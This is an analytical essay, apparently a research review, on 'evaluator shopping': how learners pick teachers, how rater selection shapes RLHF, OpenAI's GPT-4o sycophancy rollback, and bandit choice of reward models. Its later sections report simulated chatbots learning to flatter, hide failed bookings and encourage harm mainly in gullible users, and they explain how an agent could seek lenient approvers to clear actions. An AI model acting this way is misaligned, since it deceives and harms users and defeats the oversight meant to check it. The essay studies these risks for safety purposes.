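*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a learner is often better off asking a less rational teacher. Suppose a learner already knows that restaurant A is better than restaurant B, and wants to know whether the gap is half a unit or two units. A perfectly rational teacher says "A" in both cases, so the learner finds out nothing about the gap. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ says "A" 62% of the time if the gap is small and 88% of the time if it is large, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often the teacher makes mistakes.

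Barnett and colleagues turned this into a selection rule. For each teacher, the learner works out how far its beliefs would be from the truth, on average, after hearing that teacher's answer. It then asks the teacher whose answer should leave the smallest error. They tested the rule with 21 simulated teachers, whose rationalities ranged from 0 to 4, and a learner that had to learn how much diners care about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. Over 100 questions, the rule did better than picking teachers at random or always asking the most rational one. The learner began with highly rational teachers, who could tell it which features were good or bad, and moved to less rational ones as it became more confident and needed to know how good or bad those features were.

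Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the conversation and the teacher together. Their algorithm looks at every available pairing and picks the one that most reduces the volume of the region where the true reward parameters plausibly lie, a criterion that statisticians call D-optimal design. For a given conversation, a teacher's contribution is proportional to

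$$\beta^2\, p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the teacher picks the better response. The first factor rises with rationality, but $p(1-p)$ falls towards zero as the teacher stops making mistakes. The product is largest when $\beta$ times the reward gap is about 2.4, which corresponds to a teacher who is right 92% of the time. If that number is 10, the teacher almost never errs and contributes only about a hundredth as much. Liu and colleagues also let rationality vary by subject, so that a teacher can be good on economics and poor on music. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, many earlier models assumed that a teacher's expertise is the same everywhere.

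They tested the method in a simulation with 20 teachers and 1,000 answers, and on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that real people had scored. For PRISM, they sorted the annotators into 14 groups and estimated each group's rationality from the data. They then used the learned reward models to choose among existing responses and checked how highly people had rated the chosen ones.

| What the algorithm chose | Estimation error in simulation | Human score on PRISM, batches of 50 | Human score on PRISM, batches of 100 |
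|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and teachers | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Conversations only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Teachers only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (both random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, choosing teachers helped whether or not the algorithm also chose conversations. On PRISM, choosing both still came first, but its lead over random choice was a point or less. Choosing only the teachers beat random choice with the smaller batches but lost to it with the larger ones.

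These results make it harder to catch an agent shopping for evaluators. An auditor who sees a system switch from its most reliable evaluator to a less reliable one might suspect that it wants an easier judge, but a learner with no stake in the answer would sometimes make the same switch. The auditor would have to repeat the calculation to check whether the less reliable evaluator was the more informative choice.

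### Why an honest Bayesian can't shop

A Bayesian learner updates its beliefs according to the probability of each answer under each possible truth. By the conservation of expected evidence, which also makes uninfluenceable processes unriggable, it can't expect the answer to move its belief in a particular direction, whomever it asks. Let $A$ be the claim that an action is acceptable. The learner's expected belief after asking evaluator $e$ is

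$$\sum_y P(y \mid e)\, P(A \mid y, e) = \sum_y P(A, y \mid e) = P(A)$$

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up all the ways $A$ can be true, and assumes that choosing $e$ neither changes whether the action is acceptable nor reveals anything about it.

Suppose the learner thinks an action is as likely to be acceptable as not. A strict evaluator approves acceptable actions with probability 0.9 and unacceptable ones with probability 0.1. For a lenient evaluator, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.6, respectively. The lenient evaluator approves 77.5% of the time, but a learner that knows these probabilities treats its approval as weak evidence.

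| | Chance of approval | Belief after approval | Belief after rejection | Expected belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict evaluator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lenient evaluator, read correctly | 0.775 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Lenient evaluator, read as strict | 0.775 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 |

If the learner interprets both evaluators' answers correctly, asking the lenient one does not raise its expected belief. The lenient evaluator's answer also provides less information, about 0.14 bits compared with 0.53 from the strict one, so a learner seeking information will ask the strict evaluator.

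In the last row, the learner treats every approval from the lenient evaluator as if it came from the strict one. The expected belief is then $0.775 \times 0.9 + 0.225 \times 0.1 = 0.72$, so asking the lenient evaluator makes the action look better on average, regardless of how good it is. The opposite mistake, treating the strict evaluator as lenient, lowers the expected belief to 0.36, which gives an agent seeking approval a reason to avoid the strict evaluator.

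Asking again doesn't correct the error. Suppose the action is unacceptable and the lenient evaluator judges it ten times independently, giving the expected six approvals and four rejections. A learner that treats these answers as the strict evaluator's multiplies the odds that the action is acceptable by 9 for each approval and divides them by 9 for each rejection, and ends up 99% sure that it is acceptable. A learner with the right model would put the probability at 0.4% from the same ten answers.

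An observer who knows the lenient evaluator's real habits would predict the figure of 0.72. A learner that believes its own mistaken model expects to end up at 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer the lenient evaluator. To exploit the error, a system needs one part that predicts how evaluators really behave and another that keeps misreading their answers. Training by trial and error can produce this combination. If the reward depends on the final belief, training will reinforce choosing the lenient evaluator because doing so increases the reward, while the rule for interpreting answers stays as the designers wrote it. Shah raised the same objection about the robot that threw away the bananas.

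#### Getting the evaluator model right

One remedy is to estimate how reliable each evaluator is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) tested this with an agent in a small version of Pac-Man. An agent that assumed its trainer was right 80% of the time did badly when the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%. An agent that estimated the figure as it went along did well in every case. Even a trainer who is right only 20% of the time is useful if the agent knows to believe the opposite. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate the relative rationality of several teachers by having them all compare the same two items, but the method requires knowing which item is really better.

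Estimating an evaluator's reliability is not enough if its mistakes favour one answer. The lenient evaluator in the example above is right 67.5% of the time. If the learner knows that figure but assumes that wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally likely, its expected belief after asking is still 0.60. The noisy-choice model has the same limitation, because $\beta$ controls how often a teacher errs but cannot represent leniency towards a particular fault. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such models leave out systematic biases.

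Other models do include them. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes BARP, which gives each evaluator a number for how much they favour or disfavour items from a particular group. Designers still have to anticipate which biases matter, unless they have cases with known answers. They can then measure how often each evaluator approves good and bad work.

#### Crossing a threshold

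Even an agent with a perfect model of its evaluators can have a reason to shop. Its choice of evaluator doesn't change the learner's expected belief, but it does change the chance that the belief crosses a threshold. Suppose a system may carry out an action once the learner is at least 60% sure the action is acceptable. Asking the strict evaluator clears the action half the time, while asking the lenient one clears it 77.5% of the time, because the lenient evaluator's approval raises the learner's belief to 61%. An agent that earns a point for each cleared action should ask the lenient evaluator, even though 39% of the actions cleared this way will be unacceptable, compared with 10% for the strict evaluator.

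The incentive to choose the lenient evaluator disappears if the agent is also penalized for mistakes. Suppose an acceptable action earns 1 point and an unacceptable one loses 1.5, which makes 60% the break-even point. Asking the strict evaluator is then worth 0.375 points on average, and asking the lenient one only 0.025. An honest Bayesian can't expect its choice of evaluator to shift its belief in a particular direction on average, but if its designers reward it for getting permission, it can choose an evaluator that makes permission more likely.

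### One utility function for everyone

The noisy-choice methods all assume that teachers report on a single truth. Barnett and colleagues, like Freedman and colleagues, give every teacher the same utility function, and Liu and colleagues estimate one set of reward parameters for everybody. Much of the safety depends on this assumption, because under it a change of teacher can make the answers noisier but can't change what they are about.

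Sometimes the assumption is plainly true. Freedman and colleagues also apply their algorithm to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines, in which the "teachers" are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory PCR test. The survey costs about \$1.20, the antigen test \$42 and the PCR test \$62, and accuracy rises with price. The algorithm found the best vaccine while running few tests. Choosing among people may not be safe, but choosing among these tests is, because a patient is either infected or not, and what counts as an infection doesn't depend on the test.

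People can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Anna approves of a certain kind of joke 90% of the time and Ben approves of it 30% of the time, because they have different tastes. A learner starts with a 50% belief that such jokes are acceptable and treats both people as judges of this who are right 90% of the time. Its expected belief rises to 82% if it asks Anna and falls to 34% if it asks Ben. The learning process is therefore riggable, because the learner can shift its expected belief by choosing whom to ask.

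Anna and Ben are both reliable, so better estimates of their reliability wouldn't solve this. The learner has to treat "acceptable to Anna" and "acceptable to Ben" as separate facts. Asking Anna then can't shift its expected belief about either one. If the designers have also decided how to combine the two, for instance by giving each half the weight, the combined verdict is also a fact that asking can reveal but not change. So a learner can safely choose among people with different values only after someone has decided how much each person counts.

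Freedman and colleagues call the aggregation of different values an open problem in social choice theory and beyond the scope of their work. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different reward functions, such as diners with different tastes, to future research. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of rationality could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, which could lead the system to ask some groups too rarely and miss their perspectives. They suggest auditing the estimates for bias and setting fairness constraints on who gets asked.

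Because the model has only one utility function, the learner must treat every disagreement as somebody's error, and people with minority tastes look like careless raters. PRISM is an awkward dataset for this model because it was collected to study how preferences differ between people and cultures. When Liu and colleagues estimate a rationality for each of their 14 groups, a low estimate could mean that the group answered carelessly or that it wanted something else. Their algorithm still performed well when it overestimated rationality, but the simulated teachers in that test shared one reward function, so the test doesn't cover differences in values.

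Methods that learn the reward and the teachers' reliability together can even reverse a minority's votes. Shejole and colleagues let $\beta$ range from 1 for an ideal worker, through 0 for a spammer, to -1 for an adversary who reliably prefers the worse option. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale to train simulated robots, and reverse the adversaries' answers to make them useful. This works well against sabotage, but it would count the objections of people with opposite values as support.

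Hosseini and colleagues also point out that the data can't show which group of teachers is adversarial, because changing the sign of every reward and every teacher's trust value leaves the probability of every answer the same. To choose between the two possibilities, their method assumes that reliable teachers outnumber adversarial ones. When that was true, it recovered the correct sign in about 99% of their synthetic tests. An agent that could choose the teachers could therefore choose which group was the majority, and so control whose answers the learner trusts and whose it reverses.

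### Learning from people who disagree

Dropping the assumption of shared utility makes learning much harder. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are at least two types of user, a learner can't recover the ranking of options by average reward without information about who gave each answer. In an invented example, 70% of users value response A one unit more than response B, and 30% value B four units more than A. On average, B is better by half a unit. But if everyone follows the noisy-choice model with $\beta = 1$, A wins about 52% of the comparisons. Another population could produce the same 52% with A ahead on average, and a learner that sees only anonymous votes couldn't distinguish the two populations.

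*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) reports that average utility can't be recovered if each person answers only once, even when we know who gave each answer, and examines how many repeated comparisons per user would be enough. Repetition helps because how consistently a person chooses one option over another shows how strongly they prefer it, which is also why the mistakes in Barnett and colleagues' work matter.

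A learner can also learn a collection of reward functions instead of combining everyone's preferences into one, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. If 30% of annotators prefer one response to another, about 30% of the functions should score it higher. The method preserves a minority view without knowing who holds it, and Halpern and colleagues prove that a small collection can be accurate enough. But the method takes the annotators as given, so a developer who recruited more people from one side would get more reward functions on that side.

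In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat choosing whom to ask as a question of fairness. They start with preference labels that an AI model has predicted for many people, and have a budget to replace some of these with the people's real answers. Each person's answers count as evidence only about that person, so asking one person can't settle what another wants, but it can leave others poorly represented. Ding and colleagues prove that spending the budget to maximise average accuracy can leave one group arbitrarily badly served, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum requirements.

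Their method lets the developer give extra weight to a chosen group, to the people whose preferences the model predicts worst, or to both. In tests with synthetic personas and a budget covering 20% of the labels, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas sent that group over a third of the questions and made its labels 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy fell slightly for the whole population and for the worst-served tenth.

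The effect on the trained models was much smaller. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues varied the weights and then trained a model, no measure of how well it predicted people's preferences changed by more than 0.13 percentage points. Their method beat asking at random by at least 0.37 points. Choosing useful questions therefore mattered more to the final model than which personas the method favoured, at least when each persona's answers counted only for that persona.

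## Who picks the raters in human-feedback training, and is that shopping?

Developers pick most of the raters, and they often pick them partly for the answers they give. Whether that is shopping depends on what the raters are there to do. A developer who wants more of their own judgement has good reason to hire people who agree with them, but if they hire the same people to find out what the public thinks, the answers will mostly reflect the developer's own opinion.

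### Hiring people who agree with you

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, for which the researchers wanted a score of 6 out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers treated the cutoffs as soft and made the final choice subjectively.

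A cutoff like this can change a team's makeup considerably without excluding any group outright. In an invented example, 60% of the candidates share the developers' outlook and match their labels 85% of the time. The other 40% see sensitive subjects differently and match the labels 70% of the time. If the test has 20 items and the pass mark is 15, 93% of the first group pass but only 42% of the second group do. The second group's share falls from 40% of the candidates to 23% of the team.

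Suppose the like-minded raters prefer response X to response Y 80% of the time, and the dissenters do so 20% of the time. X would win 56% of comparisons if the developers hired everybody, and it wins 66% with the screened team. Under the formula that reward models usually assume, a response that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons has a lead of

$$R_X - R_Y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the screening test raises X's lead from 0.24 to 0.67, although nobody has changed their mind.

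Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because high ratings then show only that the model has learned to please them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired other contractors from the same vendors, without a screening test. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened team did, and they agreed with one another slightly more (77% of the time, compared with 73%). In another test, the researchers split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

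The results suggest that the team's tastes were not unusual, but they are weak evidence about what the screening removed. The five groups probably came from the screened team, in which case everyone in them had passed the test. People also preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, a margin so wide that raters with quite different views on sensitive subjects could have shared that preference.

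### How much the team matters

The effect of rater choice is easier to see when researchers train models on different groups' ratings and compare the models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, all from a model without safety filtering. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were about 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among white participants.

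Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores 5.0 percentage points better than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings produced scores 4.7 points better than training on Black participants'. On toxicity, training on women's ratings produced scores 3.4 points better than training on men's. In all three comparisons the stricter group's ratings produced the better-scoring model, perhaps because raters who find more fault give a model more to correct. Members of the same group also disagreed among themselves about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

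The way developers combine ratings also determines whose views count. When Ali and colleagues trained on every individual rating, toxicity fell about 53% more than when they trained on the majority vote. Some of that advantage may come from having more ratings to train on, since about three people rated each response and a majority vote turns three ratings into one.

A rater who is strict about one subject can be lenient about another. According to *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted group rated content aimed at Asians as less toxic than group members did, but rated content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A developer therefore can't correct for the make-up of a rating team by adding the same amount to every score.

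### What the raters are for

These studies show that the choice of raters can change a model, but not whether a given choice is wrong. Coyne argues that whether it is wrong depends on which of three roles the raters play. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which gives the designers a reason to follow the raters' choice because the raters made it, even if the designers think it is mistaken.

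| Role of the raters | Whom to pick | Screening for agreement with the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who would answer as the developers would | Proper |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Sound only where the developers' labels are right |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Distorts the result |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Self-defeating |

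If raters serve as an extension of the developers, their job is to report what the developers would say. The developers' labels are then a fair test of accuracy, and picking raters who match them isn't shopping. If raters serve as a source of evidence, the same test becomes doubtful. When a pharmacist and a developer disagree about a dose, the pharmacist may be the more valuable rater but would fail the test.

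In Coyne's view, raters have authority only if they represent the wider population and the developers consent to be bound by them. Choosing raters who agree with the developers removes the independence that gave their verdict authority. This is evaluator shopping even if the developers reject dissenters on every side equally, because they are still choosing raters for their answers.

Coyne's scheme is easy to apply to some real cases. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so Coyne classifies their work as extension, and a test of agreement was appropriate. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They chose workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few for very poor work.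 Coyne counts this as evidence, although the workers were less independent because they could discuss hard cases with the researchers online.

OpenAI's question about cultural groups is harder to judge. Coyne thinks it fits badly with extension and calls it a minor case of self-defeat. But Coyne also allows that designers may want their raters to track somebody else's views, and Ouyang and colleagues did want labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. If that was the aim, the question makes sense and the agreement test fits badly, because the researchers' own labels are a poor guide to what other people find offensive. The scheme shows that the two tests conflict, but we can't use it to decide which one to drop without knowing what OpenAI wanted.

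Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne places under authority, raises a similar problem. It models every annotator in a dataset and lets the practitioner choose which people or groups determine a classifier's verdict, and in what proportion. Fixing the jury in advance on grounds of fairness is an open political choice, but trying several juries and keeping the one with the most convenient verdict is shopping. The finished classifier might look the same in both cases.

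Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each kind of question. Developers could choose raters who share their taste in tone, ask a representative sample what is offensive, and leave politically contested questions to a panel with authority. Coyne also warns developers against claiming that raters serve one role while using them in another. A company that hires raters who agree with it is still fully responsible for its model, even if it defends the model by pointing to what "our raters" preferred.

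### Careless or just different

Developers can fairly reply to these objections that some raters don't do the work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption behind reward models, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. A rater who clicks without reading breaks that assumption. If a fifth of the raters choose at random, a response that 75% of people prefer wins only 70% of its comparisons, and its lead in the learned reward falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Random clicking shrinks the lead without reversing it, but a rater who saves time by always choosing the longer response teaches the model to write at length.

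An obvious remedy is to remove raters who disagree with the rest. To test this practice in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that met their needs and still included known spammers' answers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, had answered 16 questions about their work. The researchers scored everyone with three standard methods and removed the lowest scorers. Two of the methods measure agreement with other people, and the third, MACE, estimates how often each person gives the true answer.

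On the harmful-language data, simple pairwise agreement and MACE identified spammers slightly better than assuming there were none, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best when they removed 2% to 4%. On the crowdworker survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Larger cuts discarded genuine raters with unusual opinions and moved the average answer away from what the genuine raters had said.

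The methods did poorly partly because spammers didn't behave as expected. Most of them gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. A spammer who always picks the most popular answer will agree with other people fairly often and can outscore a thoughtful dissenter.

Some developers remove disputed items rather than raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models that handle several media, had a small group of PhD students annotate its data and dropped 15% of the samples because the students could not agree on which output was better. The remaining data leaves out the cases that divide people, though a reward model trained or tested on it will still score such cases in use.

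#### Checks that don't depend on agreement

Unlike a careless answer, a dissenting answer depends on the content of the question. If the developer shuffles the responses, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their final evaluations, a rater's opinions can't explain why they keep choosing the one on the left. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shoppers' intentions, lists five workers excluded for overwhelmingly favouring one option, which they chose between 65% and 72% of the time. That is strong evidence of carelessness if the correct answers are spread evenly across the options, but much weaker evidence if they aren't.

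Asking a rater the same question twice is another useful check, but inconsistent answers don't always mean the rater was careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers express a stable preference, some a weak one that shifts with the context, and some no preference at all. A rater who has no view on a question may read it carefully and still contradict themselves. The developer should give that label less weight, but has no reason yet to dismiss the rater. Repeated contradictions on easy questions would be more worrying.

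Questions with undisputed answers and records of how long people spend on each item also help, although conscientious raters sometimes fail attention checks. The developer also needs enough answers to judge by. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who supplied a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and whose gaps accounted for much of the apparent disagreement. But filtering the data also raised the agreement score between the other two annotators from 0.38 to 0.49, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the missing labels from the effect of which items remained.

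A rater who passes these checks and still disagrees is probably a dissenter. The developer may still drop them in the extension role, but in the other roles their answers are part of what the developer set out to collect.

None of these checks will catch an error that all the raters share. If stressful working conditions pushed every rater in the same direction, they would still agree with one another, so quality control based on agreement would not remove the bias, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out. Outsiders would also struggle to find it, because preference datasets do not reliably identify the raters and often lack detailed records of who received which task.

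### Handing the judging to other models

Developers can also send a preference query to an AI model instead of a person. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI judges almost the same guideline as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples. In Coyne's terms, the AI judges extend the judgement behind those examples. Wu and Lu (2026) report in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that the resulting dataset has 40 million preference pairs, so whoever labels the examples can influence far more labels than they write.

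AI judges can also be biased. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each reward model ranked answers from the language model it was built on, or from that model's relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. If a developer sends easy questions to an AI judge and hard ones to people, this kind of bias will enter the data through the questions that the routing rule classes as easy. The developer can measure the bias by also sending a random sample of those questions to people.

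#### Letting a bandit choose the reward model

Some training methods let an algorithm choose the judge. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit to pick one of four reward models for each batch of prompts. The chosen reward model ranks the language model's responses, and the language model trains on those rankings. The bandit then updates its estimate of how useful that reward model is for similar prompts.

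The bandit is not told which rankings are correct, and it doesn't look for high scores either. It earns more when the language model's training loss is lower. For one pair of responses, the main part of that loss is

$$L = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the language model, compared with an earlier version of itself, now favours the response that the reward model ranked higher. Suppose the language model already favours response A over response B by a margin of 1, and one training step barely changes this. A reward model that ranks A first produces a loss of 0.31. One that ranks B first produces a loss of 1.31, even if B is the better response.

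The criterion therefore gives an advantage to judges that agree with the model in training. Uniform leniency doesn't help a judge, because it cancels out in comparisons. The bandit favors some answers over others, which makes its choice of judge closer to evaluator shopping than an ordinary hiring test is. It also differs in this way from Active Teacher Selection, which values an answer for the decisions it improves.

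Nguyen and colleagues defend the criterion by arguing that informative, consistent rankings are easier to learn from. Their method averaged 76.3% accuracy on three reasoning tests, compared with 74.7% for choosing a reward model at random and 74.9% for always using the one with the best benchmark score. But Wu and Lu, using different models, found that the method did worse than the best single reward model on all five of their benchmarks.

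Wu and Lu's own method also uses training loss, and they acknowledge that this may favour "easy" reward models that agree with a flawed language model. They argue that such a reward model can keep the loss low only on a narrow range of responses. Because their algorithm keeps trying other reward models, the language model soon moves outside that range and the loss for the "easy" one rises. They tested how often each method picked a reward model that gave the correct label, using 2,939 human-judged pairs that at least one of their four reward models got right.

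| How the reward model was chosen | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| At random | 84.5% |
| By training loss alone | 85.7% |
| Always the best single reward model | 87.7% |
| By past accuracy on similar human-labelled pairs | 87.9% |
| By past accuracy and training loss | 88.2% |

Training loss is some guide to accuracy, but past performance on human-labelled pairs is a much better one. The comparison doesn't settle whether the bandit would favour a reward model that flatters the language model, because all four reward models were among the better performers on a public leaderboard. A stronger test would add a reward model that reliably agrees with the language model's mistakes and measure how often the bandit chooses it.

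### When users do the rating

When users rate answers, nobody has recruited or screened the raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users ask about subjects hired annotators may not know, which is a good reason to want their ratings. But a company can't supervise users the way it supervises staff, so the proposed method estimates who is paying attention. It has users choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and treats those who favour the stronger model more often as more attentive. This again selects for agreement, here with the developers' view of which model is better. The method would rate a careful user who dislikes the stronger model's style as less attentive.

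OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. In April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

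Changing the weights on different feedback signals can have the same effect as changing the raters. For example, if the main signal favours a frank answer by 1 point and users' ratings favour a flattering one by 2, the flattering answer scores higher once users' ratings have more than a third of the total weight.

Collecting more ratings would not remove such a bias if most raters shared it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira et al., 2026) analyses comparisons between a response that agrees with the user's stated view and one that does not. If raters lean towards the agreeing response by more than the reward model's average error on such pairs, the reward model learns to reward agreement itself. This can happen even when the data covers both sides of an issue, because people on each side favour agreement with their own view.

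OpenAI also had to choose between evaluators before the launch. The small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. It followed the users' feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

Coyne's roles clarify the conflict. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced designers who had absorbed its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, so they were extending the company's judgement. The users were showing what they liked. A thumbs-up is good evidence that someone enjoyed an answer, but weaker evidence that the answer was good for them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Separating the roles gives a company a reason not to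 let the users' approval cancel the testers' doubts, though it doesn't settle how much weight each role should have.

OpenAI's account establishes that the company used the ratings as a reward, that the updated model was sycophantic, and that favourable user tests outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI judged that user feedback, which "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", had probably amplified the shift, but it gave neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so the account doesn't establish that the ratings caused the sycophancy. It also doesn't show that the model chose its raters, or that OpenAI turned to users because they would be easier to please.

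After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give feedback before release. Those testers would be volunteers, so they might not resemble the people who use the finished product.

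## Do language models exploit lenient evaluators?

In simulations, language models learn to exploit lenient evaluators even without choosing who evaluates them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and gave the harmful advice mainly to them. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether deployed agents also seek out the more permissive of several possible approvers.

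### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. They used a larger model to write about 130,000 opening situations and had other language models play the users. A simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

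Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes replies marked as good more likely and replies marked as bad less likely. It doesn't need two replies to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that companies collect from users for free. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, and the researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Training the model only to imitate the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

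| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes a problem such as gambling or overspending | Supporting what the user is tempted to do | Encourage it |
| Booking: a user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
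| Politics: a user's question reveals their ideology | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These users are flawed evaluators in different ways. The booking user is uninformed because they can't see that the tool failed. The therapy user may know exactly what the chatbot is encouraging but is lenient about that one fault.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. Nobody instructed the model to deceive anyone, although its instructions in the booking setting stated that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them.

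### When only a few users reward harm

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues mixed "gameable" users with users who aren't gameable in the therapy setting. Users are gameable if a model can get good ratings from them by harmful means.

The researchers used prompts to make some users gameable and others not. In the overspending conversations, for example, the model playing a gameable user was told to rate replies as someone who wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The other users wanted the chatbot to tell them not to. The chatbot didn't see these instructions, but it did see background notes on each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

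Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the vast majority appropriately. A trained model also gave different advice for two descriptions of the same person that differed only in character traits.

An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose an ordinary user gives a cautious reply 8 points and an indulgent one 2, while a gameable user gives the cautious reply 3 and the indulgent one 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

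| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the indulgent reply | 2.12 |
| Gives everyone the cautious reply | 7.90 |
| Gives each user the reply they rate highest | 8.00 |

A model that gave only cautious replies but could choose its users would also average 8, by avoiding the gameable ones. In evaluator shopping, the agent finds an evaluator to suit its work. A model that recognises its evaluators does the reverse and changes its work to suit them, and here it earns the same reward. (The two are equal because every user has some reply they would rate at 8. If nothing satisfied certain users, the model would gain more by avoiding them.)

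Training can find this strategy without the model planning anything:

1. The model's replies vary at random, so some are more indulgent than others.
2. An indulgent reply gets a high rating from a gameable user and a low one from anybody else.
3. KTO trains on each reply together with the conversation that led to it, including the background notes. Indulgent replies therefore become more likely after notes that describe a gullible person, and less likely after other notes.
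4. In the next round, the model gives gameable users more indulgent replies, and the highest-rated of these become new examples to learn from.

In the example, a developer watching the average rating would see it rise by only 0.1 points. Gameable users' ratings would rise by 5 points, which would look like better service.

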